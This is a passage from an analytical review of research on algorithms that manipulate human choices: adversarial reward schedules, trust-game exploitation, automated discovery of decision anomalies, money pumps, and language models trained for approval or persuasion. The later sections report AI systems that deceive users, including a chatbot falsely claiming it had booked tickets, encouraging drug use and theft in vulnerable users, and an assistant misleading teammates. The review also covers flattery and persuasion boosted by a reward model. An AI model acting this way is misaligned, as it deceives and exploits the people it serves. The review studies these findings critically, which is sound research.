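### Provoking errors and building trust

The second task measured self-control. People saw 350 shapes, one after another, and had to press the space bar for the common shape (90 percent of trials) but not for the rare one. The adversary could change when the rare shapes appeared, but not how many there were. It had no access to anyone's responses during the task, so it had to find an order that would work on people in general.

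The 139 people who saw shapes in an order chosen by the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw them in random order. Dezfouli and colleagues concede that 2.2 extra errors may seem modest, but point out that the task gives an adversary very little opportunity to cause errors. They seem to have recruited the two groups at different times, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

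The adversary put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people in the training data had been more likely to press by mistake. It didn't put them all there, presumably because people who see many rare shapes in a row become alert.

The third task was a ten-round trust game in which the adversary played the trustee. In each round, a human investor received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send any number of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary chose to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled sum.

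Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. In the training data, people had invested more after a generous repayment, so the selfish adversary made high repayments at first to build trust, then cut them sharply and paid back nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75 percent to get them to send more. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee who repaid at random.

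Fairness takes planning too. If the investor sends *x* units and the trustee returns a share *r* of the tripled sum, the investor ends the round with 20 − *x* + 3*xr* units and the trustee with 3*x*(1 − *r*). These are equal when

*r* = 2/3 − 10/(3*x*).

For an investment of 10 units, the fair share is one third, and both players end with 20 units. For an investment of 5, the fair share is zero. Below 5, the investor ends with more than the trustee even if the trustee keeps everything, so no repayment can make the round fair. The fair adversary therefore also began with high repayments, to get people to invest more, and later repaid in proportion to what they sent. Among the 155 people who played against it, the gap between the two players' earnings was smaller than with the selfish adversary or with random repayments.

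Both adversaries were generous at first and played the first few rounds in much the same way. An observer who saw only those rounds could easily mistake one for the other, and a filter that flagged early generosity as manipulation would flag both.

### Whether the exploits are new

Dezfouli and colleagues describe the weaknesses their adversaries found as "distilled, implicit generalizations of the traditional cognitive biases," and leave the exact relation between the two to future research. Most of these weaknesses were already known. Psychologists had known for decades that people and animals keep doing something that is rewarded only some of the time, a pattern of reward they call partial reinforcement. People also tire during dull tasks, and swindlers have long repaid a first small loan to gain the lender's trust.

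The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy distinguishes vulnerabilities from exploits. The vulnerabilities here were mostly familiar, but the adversary worked out an exploit for each task, including which reward to place on which trial given a person's history. A persuader could learn from a catalog entry on partial reinforcement to reward people intermittently, but not that the trial after a failed switch is a good time to get rid of an unwanted reward.

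Pitting an adversary against a kind of player it wasn't trained on shows how much the details matter. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the target in simulated games.

| Adversary trained against | Played against Q-learners | Played against the human-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.4% | 58.1% |
| The human-trained model | 55.2% | 76.4% |

An adversary that had learned to exploit Q-learning, a standard theory of learning, achieved less than a third of the possible advantage over 50 percent when it faced the model of people. The comparison somewhat favors the other adversary, which had trained against the model of people, and the researchers didn't test the first adversary on real people. Other work gives independent reasons to think the standard theory is incomplete. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal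 how memory shapes human reward learning*, question the assumption that a handful of running totals can both summarize a person's past rewards and drive their next choice.

So a list of weaknesses derived from a textbook account of learning could be broadly correct but still a poor guide to what an adversary would do. Training an adversary doesn't produce a better list, though. Dezfouli and colleagues had to work out its tactics by studying simulated games, whereas a later team searched a fitted model specifically for choices that violate a theory.

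### Psychologists against models

The two-square task came from a contest that allows a more direct comparison of psychological insight with mathematical models. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) invited researchers to design reward schedules under the same budget of 25 rewards per option. A "choice architect" would rely on psychological principles, such as the primacy effect (the strong influence of first impressions), while a "choice engineer" would search for the schedule that works best according to a quantitative model of choice.

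In their own simulations, a schedule engineered for the wrong model of choice did slightly worse than an architect's simple rule of thumb. The rule of thumb, which put all of the target's rewards at the start and all of the other option's at the end, got a Q-learner to choose the target 55 percent of the time. The best fixed schedule they found for a Q-learner reached 64 percent, but one optimized for a different model reached only 53 percent.

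The contest tested the entries on more than 3,000 people. In one track, designers had to fix their schedules in advance. The most effective schedule in the study by Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein used a model called CATIE, according to *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, a Neuroscience News reprint of a university press release. Plonsky and Ido Erev had built CATIE by combining several known tendencies, such as following trends and repeating the last choice. Its schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone.

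But the margin over the best intuitive entry was small. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by a rival team, reports that the team's schedule led people to choose the target about 64 percent of the time, not significantly different from the winning schedule's rate. The team had put the target's rewards early and hidden many of the others right after a win, on the theory that people rarely switch when they have just succeeded.

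The other track allowed schedules that responded to each person's choices, and the same team won it with an algorithm based on a psychological hunch. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the idea came earlier, when colleagues trying out the team's fixed schedules kept saying they had figured out the logic. The team guessed that people like having a pattern to follow, even if it doesn't earn them more.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes RaCaS, an algorithm that at first rewarded every second click on the target option, and later every third, fourth and then fifth. If a person tried the other option, the pattern paused until they came back. The algorithm placed rewards on the other option when the person was about to complete the pattern and earn a reward from the target, and left the other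 option's remaining rewards for the end.

People chose the RaCaS target 69.8 percent of the time, more than with any other entry. But RaCaS was adaptive, which gave it a built-in advantage over fixed schedules, so its result doesn't show that intuition beats modeling in general. The best fixed schedule came from a theory-based model, and the best adaptive one came from a hand-written rule. Neither came from a network trained on people's choices, as the learner model was.

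The trained adversary's 70 percent is almost identical to RaCaS's figure. The two faced different people, so this isn't a proper comparison, but it gives no sign that the adversary had found something a good psychologist couldn't. RaCaS's designers had also thought of reward hiding on their own. The adversary's advantage is that nobody has to think of the strategy first. Dezfouli and colleagues used one method for three quite different tasks, while RaCaS would be no help in a trust game.

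It isn't clear how much of RaCaS's success came from the pattern. The contest didn't include a version that hid rewards equally well but delivered them irregularly, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that a sense of control or a dislike of uncertainty could also explain the result.

People who played against RaCaS won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have won by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won about 28, and the rest won 24.6. Each reward was worth a cent, so the loss was trivial, but someone trying to earn as much as possible would have done better to explore.

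### Can a persuader tell who will give in?

Earlier sections gave little evidence that a persuader could identify people who are especially susceptible to anchors or frames. *Attractor Inversion*, a paper by George, Iyer and colleagues listed for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, claims that a persuader could identify people who are especially susceptible to adversarial rewards. The researchers fitted very small networks of four units to people's choices in a two-option task and a task like the one with the space bar. They report that a person's baseline behavior predicted how susceptible they were (a correlation of −0.60), and that 36 percent of people were resistant.

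They analyzed where a model's preference settles if the same thing keeps happening. When a player repeatedly chooses one option and wins nothing, the preference settled at −0.24 in ordinary play and at +1.11 under an adversary. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing that option again, they correspond to probabilities of about 44 and 75 percent. On that reading, people who had faced the adversary would keep favoring an option that had stopped winning, as expected after partial reinforcement.

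The conference lists the paper twice, with abstracts that conflict on what this means. In one, adversaries "reshape the entire attractor landscape" of human decisions. In the other, George and colleagues write that adversaries change only specific parts of it, and that preferences after a win did not shift significantly in the two-option task.

There is also a statistical reason to be careful with the prediction. The abstracts don't define susceptibility, but the units they give for the slope (−0.86 logits per logit) suggest that it means how far a person's preference moved from its baseline. Such a measure will usually correlate negatively with the baseline, because the baseline is part of the calculation:

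shift = later preference − baseline.

If the later preference were unrelated to the baseline, and both varied equally from person to person, the slope would be −1 and the correlation about −0.71. A slope of −0.86 means that people who started one unit higher ended, on average, only 0.14 units higher. The reported correlation could therefore arise even if a person's baseline barely predicted their later preference.

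The source of the baselines also matters. The two tasks match those of Dezfouli and colleagues, who tested their adversaries on different people from those who supplied the ordinary data. If George and colleagues used those records, they had no earlier session for each person and must have estimated the baseline another way. A more convincing study would record people's ordinary choices, predict who will be easy to influence, and then randomly assign the same people to an adversary or an ordinary schedule.

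George and colleagues propose using their method to audit companies by fitting a small network to each user's records and flagging unusual drift. Such audits could be useful even if the predictions fail. But users also change their habits when a product gets better, so drift alone wouldn't prove that anyone had manipulated them.

### From two squares to a real product

The 70 percent figure comes from people who had a cent at stake in each choice and no reason to prefer either square. Someone who likes coffee won't take up tea because of a few well-timed discounts. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that such influence may weaken outside the laboratory, but they think a better-tuned version of RaCaS could influence choices more than theirs did.

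The learner model learns from ordinary play, but the adversary pushes players into situations that rarely occur there, where the model's predictions may be poor. The adversary may therefore exploit an error in the model that no human shares. This could be one reason the adversary in the first task did better against the model (76.4 percent) than against people (70 percent), although Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the groups of people may also have differed. The researchers kept the networks small partly to limit this problem. As a remedy, they propose testing the adversary on people, adding the new data, retraining the model and repeating the process.

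A laboratory would have to recruit new volunteers for each round, but a company with a popular app collects the data anyway. The company may also control the rewards, for example by choosing when a discount appears or when a dating app shows an attractive match. Dezfouli and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can start from existing records of ordinary behavior.

A chatbot that only talks has fewer rewards to hand out, but it can still learn when people will believe it. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions as a team, and the people didn't know that the assistant was trying to make them fail. It learned how their trust in it changed and used this to mislead them. The researchers tried one model of trust inspired by the literature and another learned from data, and reported that the assistant could harm the team with either.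 But the assistant could only choose answers to trivia questions, a much narrower choice than a chatbot has when developers reward it for changing people's minds.

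## An algorithm that generated new violations of rational choice theory

The adversary in the previous section needed no catalog, but its designers had to study simulated games to learn what it was doing. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) built algorithms whose results are easier to interpret. Each result is an anomaly, a small set of choices that a given theory of decision-making cannot explain together. Such algorithms could in principle add new entries to a bias catalog. But a persuader may not be able to use those entries, because people can choose inconsistently in ways that no one can exploit.

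### The Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais made one of the best-known anomalies by hand in 1953. He imagined a person choosing one option from each of two menus, shown here in the usual dollar version.

| Menu | Option 0 | Option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| B | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

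Allais expected people to take the certain million in menu A (A0) and the chance of $5 million in menu B (B1). Both choices seem sensible, but nobody who follows expected utility theory can make both. According to that theory, a person attaches a utility *u* to each amount of money, multiplies it by the chance of getting that amount, and picks the option with the highest total. Choosing A0 over A1 therefore means

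*u*($1m) > 0.89 × *u*($1m) + 0.10 × *u*($5m) + 0.01 × *u*($0).

Subtracting 0.89 × *u*($1m) from both sides gives

0.11 × *u*($1m) > 0.10 × *u*($5m) + 0.01 × *u*($0).

Choosing B1 over B0 means

0.10 × *u*($5m) + 0.90 × *u*($0) > 0.11 × *u*($1m) + 0.89 × *u*($0),

and subtracting 0.89 × *u*($0) gives

0.10 × *u*($5m) + 0.01 × *u*($0) > 0.11 × *u*($1m).

This is the reverse of the first result, so no utility function fits both choices, however cautious or greedy the person is. The two menus differ only in an 89 percent chance that both options share, which pays $1 million in menu A and nothing in menu B. Under the theory's independence axiom, a shared part should not affect the choice.

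Kahneman and Tversky described a simpler case in 1979. Most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. When the experimenters divided both chances by four, most people preferred a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Researchers call this reversal the common ratio effect, or the certainty effect when one of the original options is certain, as here.

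### A search for choices that a theory can't fit

Mullainathan and Rambachan treat a theory as a set *F* of allowable functions. Each function takes a menu and returns the probability that a person will pick option 1. In expected utility theory, every utility function produces one of these functions, so *F* contains the predictions for every kind of person the theory allows. The theory fails on a set of choices if no function in *F* matches them all. Such a set is an anomaly if removing any one choice would leave a set that some function in *F* does match.

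Searching for a utility function that fits people's choices is a better way to find violations of a theory than checking its axioms one at a time. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) points out that Allais's two choices don't directly break the independence axiom. The axiom links a choice between two lotteries to a choice between mixtures of them, and Allais asked only about mixtures. A program that checked each axiom against the two choices would therefore miss the violation, while one that searched for a utility function would detect it because no function fits both choices.

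Allais relied on intuition to guess where people would depart from the theory. Mullainathan and Rambachan's procedures instead use a predictive model *g*, trained on recorded choices. The first procedure is a game between two programs. One, the falsifier, picks *n* menus, *x*₁ to *xₙ*. The other picks the function *f* in *F* that comes closest to the model's predictions for those menus. A loss ℓ measures the distance between the two predictions and is zero only when they are equal. The falsifier's problem is

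max over *x*₁, …, *xₙ* of [ min over *f* in *F* of (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *g*(*xᵢ*)) ].

The falsifier searches for the menus on which the theory's best explanation of the predicted choices fits worst. If the error is zero even there, the theory can explain every set of *n* predicted choices. The search starts with single menus and moves on to pairs and larger sets only if it finds no failures.

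The program starts with random menus. It fits a utility function to the predicted choices, changes the payoffs and probabilities slightly to make the fit worse, and repeats.

The second procedure, called example morphing, uses the fact that a theory treats some different menus alike. Every function in *F* gives the same answer for Allais's menu A as for his menu B. Starting from one menu, the program works out which small changes would leave the answer of every allowable function the same. Among these, it chooses the change that most affects the model's prediction:

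new *x* = *x* − η × P(∇*g*(*x*)).

The gradient ∇*g*(*x*) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. P removes any part of that direction that would change the answer of a utility function the theory allows. To approximate P, the program samples many of these functions and removes the directions that would change each one's answer. After enough steps, it may reach a menu for which the theory requires the same choice as for the original, but the model predicts a different one.

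### From a million choices to new anomalies

Mullainathan and Rambachan first tested the procedures on simulated people whose choices followed prospect theory's account of probability, in which people give small chances too much weight and near-certainties too little. The simulation replaced the theory's value function with a straight line, which excluded loss aversion. The test produced 309 anomalies.

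They then used a dataset from Peterson and colleagues (2021), who had paid 14,711 online workers to make over a million choices from 13,006 randomly generated menus. Dropping menus with unknown odds or linked payoffs left 9,831. They trained a small neural network on 8,831 of these to predict the share of choices each option would get. On the other 1,000, its mean squared error was about 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points (√0.014 ≈ 0.12). The network was clearly more accurate than expected utility theory.

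From this network, the procedures generated 881 anomalies in which each lottery had two possible payoffs.

| Category | What happens | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Dominated consequence effect | Both options give a higher chance of their own lowest payoff. The rejected option worsens at least as much in this way, yet people switch to it. | 36 |
| Reverse dominated consequence effect | Both options give a higher chance of their own highest payoff. The chosen option improves at least as much in this way, yet people switch away from it. | 20 |
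| Strict dominance effect | The chosen option gets better and the rejected one gets worse, yet people switch. | 72 |
| Dominance violation | People pick an option that gives no better chance of reaching any amount, and a worse chance of reaching some. | 753 |

The first category includes the common ratio effect as a special case, so the procedures recovered a known anomaly without being given a description of it. Mullainathan and Rambachan believe the next two categories are new. Dominance violations were already well known and were common in the workers' choices.

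With three payoffs per lottery, the procedures generated 1,982 anomalies, including 1,634 dominance violations. Another 128 shared a new structure, in which a change seems to make one option better and the other worse, but the predicted choice moves toward the worse one.

One of these three-payoff anomalies shows why the predictions need checking. The network predicts that most people will take $4.63 for certain over a lottery that pays $4.30 (15 percent chance), $6.17 (61 percent) or $8.51 (24 percent). They would give up $1.82 on average to avoid a 15 percent chance of getting 33 cents less. Some people may be that cautious, but the network could also be wrong about this menu. The mathematical guarantee for the falsifier's search depends on the model's largest error on any menu, and good average accuracy doesn't rule out a large error somewhere. Like the adversary trained on a learner model,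 the search may find the model's mistakes instead of people's.

### A strict dominance anomaly, step by step

One of the simulated people made these choices, with payoffs and chances rounded.

| Menu | Option 0 | Option 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% chance of $6.71, 78% chance of $8.98 | $7.17 for certain | Option 1 |
| B | 49% chance of $6.71, 51% chance of $8.98 | 45% chance of $7.17, 55% chance of $8.04 | Option 0 |

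From menu A to menu B, option 0 becomes more likely to pay its lower amount, while option 1 gains a chance of paying more than $7.17. Anyone who follows expected utility theory and prefers more money to less must therefore value B1 above A1, and A0 above B0. This person chose A1 over A0, so the full ranking should be

B1 > A1 > A0 > B0.

Yet the person picked B0 over B1.

The simulated person's way of weighing probabilities explains the switch. In a lottery with two payoffs, an amount with probability *p* gets the weight

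0.726 × *p*^0.309 ÷ (0.726 × *p*^0.309 + (1 − *p*)^0.309).

For A0, the weights are 0.329 and 0.518, which add up to only about 0.85. The lottery is therefore worth 0.329 × $6.71 + 0.518 × $8.98, or about $6.86. The certain $7.17 has a weight of 1, so it keeps its full value and this person prefers it. In menu B, both options are uncertain and both lose about 16 percent of their weight. B0 is worth about $6.61 and B1 about $6.41, so the person now prefers B0. Option 1 has a better payoff in menu B, but losing its certainty mattered more to this person.

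### What people chose

A generated anomaly is only a hypothesis about what people will do. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, recommend testing such hypotheses on fresh data. Mullainathan and Rambachan did this with 1,047 people recruited online. They chose 60 of the network's anomalies, half with two payoffs per lottery and half with three, and left out the dominance violations. Each person answered 30 questions, one for each of the two menus in 15 anomalies. Participants who passed the attention checks received $4 and the outcome of one lottery they had chosen, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

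The table compares their rates of violation with the rates that Mullainathan and Rambachan cite for older anomalies, all from experiments with real payments.

| Anomaly | Violated expected utility theory |
|---|---|
| Dominated consequence effect | 11.4% |
| Strict dominance effect | 8.5% |
| New three-payoff structure | 7.2% |
| Allais paradox (Blavatskyy and colleagues, 2022) | 16% |
| Common ratio effect (McGranaghan and colleagues, 2024) | 15.6% |
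| Certainty effect (Jain and Nielsen, 2023) | 8.3% |

Mullainathan and Rambachan consider the new violation rates to be in line with the old ones. The new rates are close to the rate for the certainty effect but well below the averages for the other two, although more than 15 percent of people violated the theory on several individual anomalies. After correction for multiple tests, the rate was significantly above zero for 26 of the 30 two-payoff anomalies and 22 of the 30 three-payoff ones.

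A rate above zero is weak evidence, because people make careless mistakes. Someone who prefers option 1 in both menus but picks the wrong option one time in ten will choose option 1 in the first menu and option 0 in the second 9 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.1). Mullainathan and Rambachan estimated how often people would have to make such mistakes to explain the results. The median was 8.1 percent for dominated consequence anomalies, 13.7 percent for strict dominance anomalies and 6.1 percent for three-payoff anomalies. For a few anomalies, it was nearly 20 percent. Mistakes could plausibly explain many of the results, though perhaps not the largest ones. The older effects have the same problem. In experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, 12.9 percent of people showed the common ratio effect in reverse, almost as many as showed the effect itself.

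Lim and Strzalecki add that random error can produce reversals that look systematic. For a person who values money in proportion to its amount, the expected values of the options in Kahneman and Tversky's first menu differ by $200, but those in the second differ by only $50. The same amount of random error will therefore change the second choice more often. Lim and Strzalecki propose replacing the 80 percent chance of $4,000 in the first menu with a lottery that pays $4,000 (20 percent), $3,000 (75 percent) or nothing (5 percent). The difference is then $50 in both menus, so people who follow expected utility theory with this kind of error should pick the riskier option equally often in each. If they don't, this kind of error can't explain the reversal. Mullainathan and Rambachan's menus aren't matched in this way.

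These figures come from the April 2024 version of the paper. Mullainathan and Rambachan revised it in September 2025, so the final numbers may differ. Their *Replication Package* (2026) contains the paper's replication files, but isn't an independent repeat of the experiment.

### What random menus can reveal

Lim and Strzalecki also question where the network's knowledge comes from. They prove that if an experimenter draws payoffs at random from a continuous range, expected utility theory can explain any set of answers, because each menu then has its own amounts of money and a utility function can give each new amount whatever value the answers require. They checked the individual choices in Peterson and colleagues' dataset and found no violations of the theory. They ask how a model could learn to distinguish people who follow the theory from people who don't if its training data can't be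 used to tell them apart.

The objection is weaker once the theory also assumes that people prefer more money to less. Of the 2,035 people whose menus could have revealed a violation of this stricter version, 414 violated it. Mullainathan and Rambachan's procedures use the stricter version too. The network can also learn from similar menus that different people answered and predict choices for pairs no one saw. But those predictions depend partly on how the network interpolates between menus, so the experiment with new people is much better evidence that the anomalies are real.

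The new categories are also incomplete. Lim and Strzalecki simulated the same people without random error in their choices and searched 749,700 pairs of menus. They found between 293 and 834 anomalies for each person, none of which belonged to the three categories of reversal in the table. They think Mullainathan and Rambachan's method favored the most extreme cases. An algorithm can therefore add entries to a catalog without guaranteeing that it is complete.

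### From an inconsistency to a profit

A persuader does not profit just because a person's two choices contradict each other. If someone takes the certain $1 million in menu A and the chance of $5 million in menu B, whoever offered the menus has to pay for two generous lotteries.

The persuader needs a money pump to profit from the inconsistency itself. This is a series of trades that the person is happy to make one at a time but that leaves them with what they started with and less money. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. A trader could charge them a few cents for each swap until they had their original fruit back. The trader must control every offer and have the goods to trade, and the person must want each swap enough to pay for it, keep the same preferences throughout and fail to notice that the trades are leading back to the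 start.

Allais's two choices don't form a cycle, because they involve four different lotteries and nobody offered to trade a lottery from one choice for a lottery from the other. The common ratio effect comes closer to forming one. Suppose a customer has a ticket with a 25 percent chance of winning $3,000.

1. She pays $10 to exchange it for a 20 percent chance of $4,000. The seller runs the new lottery in two draws. The first, which also decides the old ticket, gives her a 25 percent chance of reaching the second, and the second pays $4,000 with a probability of 80 percent.
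2. If she loses the first draw, she gets nothing, as she would have with the old ticket, and has lost $10.
3. If she wins it, she has an 80 percent chance of $4,000. She prefers $3,000 for certain, so she pays another $10 to switch.

Either way, she gets what her original ticket would have paid, minus the fees. The seller earns $12.50 on average ($10 + 0.25 × $10) and takes no risk, because her old ticket covers the $3,000. But the scheme may fail if she learns about the two draws at the start. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that describing a lottery in stages can change what people choose. The people in the experiments also didn't have to pay to act on their preferences.

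The strict dominance example has a similar weakness. B1 is clearly better than A1, and A0 is clearly better than B0. If a person recognizes this and still makes the two choices in the table, a trader can lead them from B1 to B0, then to A0, to A1 and back to B1, charging for every swap. To avoid this circle, a person who makes those two choices has to prefer a clearly worse lottery in at least one comparison. The simulated person does this. He values B1 at only $6.41, so he would trade it for a certain $7.17, although B1 always pays at least that much. The trader would gain about 48 cents on average (0.55 × $0.87).

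Mullainathan and Rambachan didn't offer people such trades, so they haven't shown that any of their anomalies works as a money pump. The strict dominance anomalies have the right structure for one, but participants who switched by mistake have no stable preference to exploit, and others would probably notice if someone offered them $7.17 for a lottery that couldn't pay less.

Dominance violations may be more useful to a persuader, since a single menu is enough. A seller who supplies both options can keep the difference whenever a customer picks the worse one. Something similar happens in the options market. *Overvaluing simple bets* found that people who bought certain binary options, which pay either a fixed amount or nothing, lost an average of 34 percent of the price by passing up a product that was better in every case. The paper attributes this to the value small investors place on simple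 bets, and proves that prospect theory can't account for the results. A persuader who relied on the standard theory of bias might therefore miss this opportunity.

A persuader can also profit from someone who is perfectly consistent. A person who dislikes risk may pay far more for phone insurance than it will return on average, and expected utility theory can explain the purchase. The falsifier would miss this sale because it scores menus by how badly the theory fails. A seller with the same network would do better to search for the menu with the highest expected profit, weighting the profit on each option by the predicted share of customers who choose it. Such a search would be closer to the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained.

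All of these methods require control over the options. As with defaults, an AI agent that selects which insurance policies or investments a customer sees can therefore use these methods more easily than a chatbot that only talks to the customer.

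## Language models optimized to persuade, and what their advantage rests on

Even when a chatbot controls only its words, developers can optimize them by rewarding the model for replies that have the intended effect. Approval is the easiest effect to record, because users already click thumbs-up buttons. Finding out whether a reply changed someone's mind takes more work.

### Training on users' approval

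Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users, played by other language models. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the simulated users gave the model's conversations a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained it to produce more of what the users liked.

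Within a few rounds, the model was doing harmful things that pleased users. It told users that it had booked their tickets when the booking tool had failed, and it encouraged users in therapy-style chats who wanted to take drugs or steal.

In one version of the therapy chats, only 2 percent of users rewarded this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from the background information it received about each user, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers hadn't told it to look for susceptible people, but they had made these users fairly easy to identify, because the background hinted that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The researchers report that the model still learned to target such users when the background didn't call them gullible.

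Filtering the training data sometimes backfired. When another model removed conversations in which the chatbot lied about a booking, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. Scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often did not change. No real people took part, so we can't tell from the experiment how often such training would go wrong in practice.

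Later work by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, helps to explain when a model will single people out. The researchers trained a model of similar size on simulated users' emotional reactions. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model couldn't see which ones. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 posts by people asking Reddit whether they had behaved badly, half of whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. For every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers during training, the model became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to side with at-fault posters without naming any fault of theirs. It treated people who had asked for an honest answer almost the same as people who hadn't. The model targeted the validation-seekers only when it could see users' wishes during training.

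So a model may learn to exploit susceptible users if it can tell who they are, and to flatter everyone a little more if it can't. An auditor who looked only for unequal treatment would miss the general flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes mathematically how training on human preferences can strengthen a model's tendency to flatter. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimize language models for users' well-being, notes that OpenAI has rolled back updates that made its models overly flattering.

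### Training models to change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models changed people's political views. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 at the start and again at the end. In between, most of them discussed it in writing with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for, from a politically balanced set of 707. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing any pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

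In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points more than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained. The table shows how much various changes to the models increased persuasion.

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
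|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalization | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equal in scale and differ in post-training, the training a developer gives a model after the initial stage. Their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.19 points that the overall trend predicts for a model with 100 times as much computing power. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

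To personalize the conversations, the researchers gave the models people's starting opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, party and other details. No method of personalization increased persuasion by more than 1 point. But a model without a profile can still respond to what a person writes, so the comparison doesn't measure everything a chatbot gains by adapting to its listener.

### Choosing the best of twelve replies

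The reward model in the table is a language model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's view had moved. It then worked like this:

1. The chatbot drafts at least 12 possible replies to the user's latest message.
2. The reward model reads the conversation so far and predicts how persuasive each reply would be.
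3. The chatbot sends the reply with the highest score, and the steps repeat after the user answers.

The reward model learns from records of how people responded, like the adversary in the two-square task, and nobody gives it a list of tactics. The chatbot often had instructions to use a particular strategy, but all the drafts for a conversation followed the same instructions, so the reward model couldn't make the chatbot more persuasive by switching to a better strategy.

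A simple calculation shows what the gain depends on. Suppose the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of 12 will then be about 1.63σ better than a random draft. If the reward model's predictions correlate with the true effects at *r*, its choice gains about

1.63 × *r* × σ.

With 20 drafts, the multiplier rises only to 1.87. A better predictor would help more than adding drafts, and neither would help much if the drafts were nearly alike. The researchers suggest that commercial models gained less because their replies vary less.

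The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. This made Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest computing resources could therefore build a strong persuader if they had enough records of past conversations and their results.

### Facts against psychological strategies

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly gave the model one of eight instructions in each conversation. The basic one said only to be as persuasive as possible. Five others asked for a particular approach:

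- information (presenting many facts and much evidence)
- storytelling
- norms (showing that other people agree)
- moral reframing (tying the position to the listener's own moral values)
- deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing)

Another instruction used techniques from debates in the British Parliament, and the last described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

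The information instruction worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction, which simply told the model to be persuasive. The next-best instruction had an effect 1.37 points larger than the basic one. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

This tests the bias catalogs only indirectly, because none of the instructions asked for anchors, defaults or warnings about losses. Norms come closest to a typical catalog entry, and moral reframing is a kind of emphasis framing. The results also depend on how well the models carried out each strategy. Deep canvassing, for example, starts with listening, which leaves fewer exchanges for argument. Still, the results agree with Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro, in which instructions to manipulate people added little.

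To find out why information worked, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but the 95 percent interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. Across all the randomized conditions, information density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects.

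So there may be other causes. The reward model increased the open models' claims by only 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, this accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. The first few claims may be worth more than later ones, but the reward model had probably also learned to reward something else. The analysis counted claims but not anchors or frames, so some of the cataloged biases may have contributed.

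### More claims, and more false ones

A language model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. In a sample, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the information instruction, 62 percent of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent with a different instruction. The model also made more claims with the information instruction, so people heard about twice as many accurate claims but more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

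The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the wider data, the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods may appear because a model that has to produce many facts runs short of accurate ones.

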